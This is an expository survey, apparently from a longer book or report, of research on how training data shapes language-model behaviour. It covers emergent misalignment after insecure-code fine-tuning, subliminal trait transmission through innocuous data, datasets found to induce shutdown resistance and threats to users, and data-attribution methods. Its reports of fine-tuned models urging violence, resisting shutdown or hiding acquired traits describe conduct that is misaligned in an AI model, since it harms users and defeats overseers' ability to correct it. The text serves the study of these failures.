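Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had made this argument about toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so a reduction in clean text could not explain any harm.

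They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was an instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. They also used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives toxicity scores from an automatic classifier, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

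| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. After any of the three treatments, it was the less toxic of the two. The benefit was usually greatest when 4chan made up 10% to 15% of the training text.

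Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so concepts have to share directions. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

When this measure of entanglement is close to 1, pushing the model away from one concept also pushes it away from another. In a tiny network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, a simple classifier reading the model's activations was also slightly better at recognising toxic text if the model had been trained on 4chan text.

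Stronger steering reduces general ability more, which complicates the comparison. Medium steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan data and strong steering of the clean one left them about equally good at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The case for including toxic text therefore depends on the treatment and the test, and there is no such case if someone uses the model without any treatment.

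### Fine-tuning that spreads beyond its subject

Fine-tuning can change more than the behaviour its examples demonstrate, contrary to what developers usually expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with unrequested security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

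*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither control had the same effect. The insecure code in the security-course control was nearly identical to the code in the main experiment, so the code alone could not have caused the misalignment.

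Training on bad advice can have a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Nadaf describes two kinds of explanation. In the first, the training examples are evidence about their author. Someone who quietly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably careless or malicious in other ways, so a model that learns to imitate this author changes its answers on every subject. In the second, bad behaviour spreads as a by-product of optimisation, because some of the parameter changes that help a model write bad code also affect its other answers. *Follow the Gradient* summarises a related argument that "behave badly everywhere" is a simpler and more stable solution than "behave badly only in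 code".

To test the first explanation, Nadaf looked for a representation of bad character in Qwen2.5, an open 14-billion-parameter model, before any such fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, each time after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. Only the description of the speaker changed, so it accounted for the difference in the model's activations on the answer. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects. The directions of these differences had an average overlap of 0.51 between subjects, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

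Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. A fixed number of bad examples caused more misalignment when spread over four subjects than when limited to one. This fits the idea that the examples are evidence about an author, since bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of bad character than bad advice on one.

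However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so the intervention did not isolate the spread. The written answers from Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the original contrast between the two kinds of code. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the classroom version. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of the first training step, where it was about 7% of the total effect.

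The spread is difficult to measure. Usually, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues point out that the resulting rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. They built a test with 3,202 questions on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The test leaves out questions on the subject of the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it is repeating what it learned, which doesn't show that the effect has spread to other subjects.

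They applied this test to eight open models and 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened, so a developer who checks only the overall rate might choose the wrong remedy.

They also compared nearly every model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts. These controls matter because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code and then tried to get harmful responses from it. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 40.8% to 45.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and rose more, to 47.9%, after fine-tuning on secure code.

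Harmless examples can also change how a model answers questions on other subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a nineteenth-century persona, meaning that the models answered other questions as if they were living in that century. The idea that examples are evidence about their author would also explain this, since most people who used those names lived long ago. However, Ye and colleagues note that such side effects sometimes fail to appear when researchers repeat the same fine-tuning.

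### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person can see what is unusual about the insecure code or the old bird names, but Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They call this subliminal learning, and published their results in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*.

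In the basic experiment, researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A teacher that generally tended to misbehave could also pass on that tendency through numbers.

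Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with ordinary sentences. Their teacher, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 for elephants, wolves and owls.

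They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as one calling them "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults did not significantly change it, so the mention of dolphins alone did not cause the rise. A developer who checked only the meaning of these sentences would have expected the preference to fall or stay the same.

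The teacher's instruction slightly changes the probabilities of what it writes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this for each piece of text with a gap:

G = log P(text, given the owl prompt) − average log P(text, given neutral prompts)

Suppose 10% of a neutral model's digits are sevens, compared with 12% for the teacher, a model prompted to love owls. Each seven adds ln(0.12/0.10), or about 0.182, to the gap between the log-probabilities the two models assign to a text, and every other digit subtracts ln(0.90/0.88), or about 0.0225. In the teacher's text, the gap grows by an average of 0.12 × 0.182 − 0.88 × 0.0225, or about 0.002 per digit. This is too small to notice in one sequence, but it adds up to about 210 over 100,000 digits. Liu and colleagues prove that the average gap in a teacher's own output is never negative, and is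 positive whenever the prompt changes what the teacher writes.

They also found evidence that these small gaps accumulate during training. A single example's gap only weakly predicted how far training on it moved the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

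The trait passed much less strongly between different kinds of model, because a student model responds only to the part of the signal that its own probabilities reflect. In one experiment, penalizing movement towards the trait reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. The penalty works only if the developer already knows which trait to look for.

### Whether subliminal learning depends on the training method

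In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is a fragile result of one fine-tuning method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a table of original parameters, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is called the rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, full fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers, but LoRA with rank 8 trains only 16,000. Many developers use it because it is cheaper.

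Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank while training 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on number sequences. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. Each of these preferences weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

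The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no prompt, and 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. It had apparently tied the preference to the prompt used in training.

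*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, a later study by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict this. It found subliminal learning in eight tasks beyond those already known to transmit animal preferences. Seven were new, including listing colours or minerals and summarising news stories. Cloud and colleagues had already used the eighth, solving maths problems, to transmit misalignment. Lists of names passed on all nine animal preferences tested. News summaries passed on a love of whales almost perfectly but a love of giraffes not at all.

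These results show that many kinds of data can carry a trait, but they do not resolve Nief and colleagues' objection, because every experiment used LoRA at rank 8 on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results partly support the point about prompts, since in the two tasks that involved step-by-step reasoning, the preference was weak until the researchers made the test questions more like the training prompts.

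Gisler and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases does not resolve the dispute either, because it used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. Cloud and colleagues had also found strong effects with it. Until someone finds subliminal learning with full fine-tuning, the evidence suggests it is a risk mainly for developers who use LoRA and train on data from the model they are training or a closely related one.

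Egan and colleagues also propose a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the changes in its parameters. The trait should cause much the same change each time, while the changes from learning skills should vary with the task. The method roughly divides the average change in each direction by its variance, so a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 5 scores 1. Removing the direction this method found eliminated the animal preferences with almost no loss of skill. The method needs several datasets from the same teacher and could miss a trait that appears in only some of them.

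### Predicting side effects before they happen

Developers would prefer to find side effects by inspecting the data before they train or release a model, but they do not always manage to. Ye and colleagues, of the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, mention a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic discovered this effect only after releasing the model.

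The researchers used automated search to assemble 6,575 small datasets, each of which raises the rate of at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. An automatic judge rated many of them just as natural as real fine-tuning data. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion. The same was true of 53% of the most surprising datasets, whose effects none of three language models could predict.

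Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 predictions, and 63% were correct. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was correct 86% of the time.

Most datasets caused more than one behaviour, and any of them counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 50%. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also caused. Always giving that answer would have scored about 67% under the looser scoring, slightly more than the researchers did. The model's 57% is therefore better evidence of its skill than its 86% under the looser scoring. The side effects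 were often modest, and the datasets had only about 150 examples each, so larger and more varied datasets may be easier or harder to judge.

Wang, Xu and colleagues try to predict the side effects of fine-tuning from a model's activations. They run the data through the model before fine-tuning, average its activations, and add this average to the activations while the same model answers test questions. They use the changed answers to forecast what fine-tuning would do. On one model, this took roughly a fifth of the computer time that fine-tuning did. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named each favourite after training on data chosen to look harmless.

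| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good, but the third greatly underestimates the effect and the fourth is in the wrong direction. The forecast also depends on how strongly the average is added. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who did not yet know the answer would find it harder to choose the strength.

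A model's behaviour on the subject of its training data can help to predict its behaviour elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models under many settings on examples of unsafe advice or sycophancy. They then measured how often each model showed the behaviour on the training subject (p) and on another subject (q). The two rates followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

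Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For example, if a is −1 and b is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time will give unsafe home-repair advice about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the home-repair rate rises to 31%.

Each pair of subjects had its own line, but different models mostly followed the same line for a given pair. Across many comparisons, lines fitted to four models explained a median of about two-thirds of the variation in the fifth model's unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in its sycophancy. A developer still has to train the model and measure its behaviour on the training subject, because the method does not predict from the data alone.

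Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so settings that reduced the spread also weakened what the model learned. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes, which suggests that the spread of unsafe advice, unlike subliminal learning, does not depend on LoRA. Training only the last three layers did reduce the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs, with a slope b of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for training the first three. The choice of layers made little difference to sycophancy, which spread to new subjects almost completely.

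### Training for good conduct

Developers also want some effects of fine-tuning to spread. If they train a model to be honest in a few thousand conversations, they hope it will be honest in all the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied what else changes when a developer trains a model on a single value. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and fine-tuned four open models on individual values. Then they tested how often the models followed each of the other values in situations where two values conflict.

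Their score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved or, if the model got worse, the share of its existing adherence that it lost, expressed as a negative number. A model that sided with fairness in 60% of conflicts before it was trained on honesty and in 80% afterwards would score 0.5, because training closed half the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30% would score −0.5.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's activations when it applied each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. No similarity measure could do better than about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on value A can affect value B differently from how training on B affects A. The people who write a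 model's constitution may therefore be unable to tell from its wording which values will reinforce each other in training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues, reports Anthropic's tests of several kinds of training material on older Claude models. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as similar documents had in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on it, but not its behaviour in separate audits.

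Good conduct does not always spread this well. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability Team Priorities Update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on insecure code and bird names, because researchers designed or searched for many of the datasets whose effects spread. Those experiments show that a narrow dataset can change a model's conduct broadly, but not how often an ordinary one does.

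## Tracing a model's output back to training examples

The experiments so far change the data and measure the effect on a model. A developer whose model gives a biased answer has to work backwards from the answer to the examples that caused it. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Testing every document this way in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

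### Influence functions

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a model's output would change if its developer removed one training example. It comes from the statistics of the 1970s. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. For a model trained on n examples, the estimate is

change in the query's loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(query) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(example)

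The query is the output the researcher wants to explain, and L is the loss. A gradient, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases. The example's gradient describes how training on the example would change the parameters, and the query's gradient describes which parameter changes would affect the query.

H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying the training example's gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the parameters. Parameters change more where the rest of the data constrain them less. If the resulting influence score is positive, removing the example would make the model worse at the query.

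Suppose a restaurant uses a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts every delivery will take θ minutes. The restaurant trains the model on 100 past deliveries with the loss ½(x − θ)², where x is the actual time. The value of θ that minimizes the total loss is the average delivery time, 30 minutes. One of the 100 deliveries took 80 minutes, and the restaurant wants to know how it affected the prediction for a new delivery that took 25.

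1. The example's gradient is θ − x, or 30 − 80 = −50.
2. H is 1, because this loss has the same curvature everywhere.
3. Removing the example therefore moves θ by about −50/100, from 30 to 29.5.
4. The query's gradient is 30 − 25 = 5, so its loss changes by about 5 × −0.5 = −2.5.

If the restaurant removes the slow delivery, the average falls to 29.495 and the query's loss falls by 2.40. The estimate is close because one delivery in 100 has little effect on the average. With only five deliveries and the same average, the formula would predict that the loss falls by 50, but it would rise by about 16.

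H matters more in models with many parameters. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 7s from 1s. When they left H out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7. When they included H, many of the harmful training images were other 7s, which looked very different to the model.

For a logistic regression that recognised all ten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of actually removing training examples. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.86, although training after each removal continued from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch.

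### What goes wrong in neural networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the one set of parameters with the lowest loss. A neural network usually has many equally good solutions, and developers often stop training before it reaches any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much each broken assumption contributes to the gap between estimated and actual effects.

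Three differences accounted for most of the gap between the estimate and actual retraining. Retraining from a random start can lead to a different solution even if the removed example hardly mattered. If the original training stopped early, retraining also changes the parameters because it goes on for longer. Finally, researchers usually add a small constant to H to make it invertible, which keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones. The errors from treating the change as linear and from inverting H only approximately were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

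Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give good estimates of how the present model would change if one training example were removed while the model's predictions and parameters stayed close to their current values. Developers can use these estimates to find mislabelled data, but not to determine whether a new model, trained from scratch without the example, would give the same biased answer.

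Other methods follow the whole training run and estimate how leaving an example out of one step would alter every later step. Most of them assume plain gradient descent, although developers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this mismatch. The correction raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. The errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the omitted example, so the estimates are least reliable for examples used early in training.

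### Approximations for language models

A language model with 125 million parameters has a Hessian with about 16 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three ways around this problem:

- GradSim, short for gradient similarity, leaves H out and compares the gradients of the example and the query directly.
- TrackStar replaces H with a table of how the entries of the gradients vary together. This gives less weight to directions that many gradients share.
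- K-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its part of H with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this replaces 5.6 trillion entries with 10 million.

To save space, Sindlinger and colleagues also compressed the gradients at random. They then compared only the directions of the gradients, so that a few examples with very large gradients would not dominate the results.

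*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model in two opposite directions, by gradient ascent and gradient descent, and compares the loss on training examples under the two versions. The method does not need a gradient for every training example. The paper reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch.

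### A test with known answers

In most earlier studies of language models, nobody knew which training examples an accurate tracing method should find. To address this, in a November 2026 experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the original model answered correctly and the second model got wrong. The original model had presumably learned these answers from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences highly.

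The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on a wrong one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property, for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
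|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC worked best for all four patterns. TrackStar worked best for facts, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 26%.

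The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For "himself" and "herself", all of its top ten sentences had the right property. It did as well as the best influence method on the "which girls" pattern and worse on everything else.

However, the comparison on facts was unfair to keyword search. Subtracting its score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" cancels out "Paris", which leaves a search for only "France". Keyword search did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by their scores for the correct statement only.

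This fits two findings from 2025 that Sindlinger and colleagues recount. Chang and colleagues found that keyword search was better than TrackStar, the method they had developed, at retrieving text that states a fact. Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

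A sentence without the property may still have helped the model. Many of the other highly ranked sentences shared something with the pattern, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because ignoring the length of the gradients gives each word in a short text more weight.

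Retraining was also a less convincing check for facts than for grammar. When the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens was retrained without the supporting sentences, it got 52 facts wrong that the original model had got right, but it also got 30 right that the original had got wrong. Some of the 52 may therefore have changed by chance or because competing answers had become less common. The researchers trained only one model for each condition.

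### Evidence that does not look like evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to search for text that teaches a grammatical pattern without containing it. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then removed these sentences and retrained the models from the same starting parameters, with the data in the same order.

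For every pattern and every model, removing the pattern's sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test also lowered accuracy less. Removing one pattern's sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on the other patterns by 0.3.

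This is the best evidence that influence scores can find text that affects a language model's behavior, including text that a person or a keyword search would overlook. However, it applies to large groups of sentences and does not show that any single sentence's score is accurate. The largest losses were mostly on patterns the models had not learned well to begin with.

### Tracing a concept instead of a single answer

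A single answer contains many details unrelated to the behaviour a developer cares about. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures influence on a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". The method replaces the gradient of the query's loss in the formula with the gradient of v · a, where a is the model's activations on the query.

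In one example, a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this output to training texts about legal terms and tax relief, while the concept version traced it to texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Removing the examples chosen by the concept method lowered the ratings more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

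They also tried a much faster method, which skips the gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the direction v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. On a real collection of conversations, a model trained on only the 5% of examples rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them (both scored 67), and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mistakes in mathematics, where the harmful examples had little in common with the evil answers they led to. Because it needs only the model as it was before fine-tuning, developers could also use it to predict side effects.

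### Removing influential examples or rewriting them

If an example caused a behaviour, removing it should weaken that behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by studying how four open models decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted.

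The researchers then kept the questions but rewrote the responses. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals and less often when they were answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

Influence scores can therefore help a developer decide which examples to edit. Rewriting an example is less useful for finding causes, because it adds information that the original did not contain. Deleting the example is a better test, and the weak effect of deletion is evidence against treating a high score as proof that an example caused the output.

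Deleting training examples did work for Dai and colleagues and for Kowal and colleagues. It may have worked for Dai and colleagues because they trained their models from scratch, while a model that is about to be fine-tuned may already have learned from pretraining when to decline. Half of the examples in Kowal and colleagues' data taught the harmful behaviour, so there were many more such examples to remove.

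### Finding the source of a biased prediction

The clearest successes in tracing bias to training examples come from simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 children had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data.

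Influence functions showed that, for a child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential patient. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature marking a patient as a child.

All four records were correct, however. The problem was the 20 missing records, and missing records have no influence scores. The method led to the right part of the data, but a person still had to work out that children were missing from it, as is the case with any representation bias.

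*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) traced gender bias in models that represent each word as a list of numbers back to the *New York Times* articles they were trained on. It measured how much more closely the models linked male words with science and female words with the arts than the reverse. The articles that increased this bias most were mainly about male engineers and scientists, while many of those that reduced it most were interviews with female doctors or scientists. Counting how often the test words appeared together would have missed some of the most influential articles. However, many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test, so a different choice of test words might have led to different articles.

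With language models, the training examples identified also depend on the tracing method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately in how they ranked the training examples, but those based on different kinds agreed little. Two developers using different methods could therefore trace the same biased answer to different documents.

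A bias may also have no single source. In the earlier example of a clinic with one rule for two groups, removing any one record would not have changed the rule. Similarly, if a stereotype appears in thousands of documents, each may have a low score because the model would still learn the stereotype from the others. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of a whole group of patients.

These methods can identify the source of a biased prediction in a small model if the fault lies in records the dataset contains. They cannot yet do so reliably for a large language model, though they can suggest which documents to examine. To confirm the result, a developer would have to do what Dai and colleagues did: remove the whole group of suggested documents, retrain the model, and compare the effect with that of removing a random group of the same size. None of these language-model studies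 tested a bias against a social group. People outside the company that made a model can rarely use these methods, because the calculation requires both the model's parameters and its training data.

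## Audits of the datasets themselves

An audit, unlike tracing, needs only the data. Auditors count, sample or test a dataset's contents without training the model that will use it, although they do train small helper models to sort millions of items that nobody has time to read. They can find a fault before anyone deploys a model, but an audit shows only which patterns a model could learn, not whether it has learned them.

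### Name that dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of 12 object-recognition datasets an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset!" With 1,000 training images from each dataset, it named the correct dataset for new images 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

Some of this was unsurprising, because some collections had more city streets and others more single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

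If the collections were random samples of the same world, an image would contain no information about its source, and no classifier could beat guessing on new images. Suppose instead that 30% of the pictures in collection A have a white background, compared with 10% in B. A classifier that answers "A" for white backgrounds and "B" for everything else is right for 30% of A's pictures and 90% of B's, or 60% overall. For two datasets of equal size, the best possible accuracy is

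½ + D/2

where D is the largest gap between the datasets in how common any one property is. In this example D is 0.2. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, some property, possibly a complicated one, must be at least 70 percentage points more common in one dataset than in the other.

These differences matter when a model is used on images from another dataset. Torralba and Efros's models for finding pictures of cars scored 53.4% on average on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Part of the problem was that a model also learns what is not a car from its training dataset. When the researchers tested car detectors against car-free images from all the datasets, performance fell by about 20% for three popular datasets.

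Over the next decade, researchers built far larger and more varied collections from the web. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three of them: photographs from Flickr, 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and a billion images from Common Crawl. A network trained on a million images from each was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

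As a control, Liu and He split one collection at random into three pretend datasets. Accuracy on new images fell to about 33%, the level expected from guessing. To check whether the network was only detecting traces of file compression, they shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which should destroy most such traces. The network was still 78.4% accurate. A follow-up, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), traced much of the difference between datasets to the objects in the pictures and how they are arranged.

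An ordinary image model apparently learns the features that distinguish these datasets even when it isn't trained to tell them apart. Liu and He took a model trained without labels on ImageNet, a separate collection, and fitted a simple classifier to its activations. The classifier identified which of the three web collections an image came from with 76.2% accuracy.

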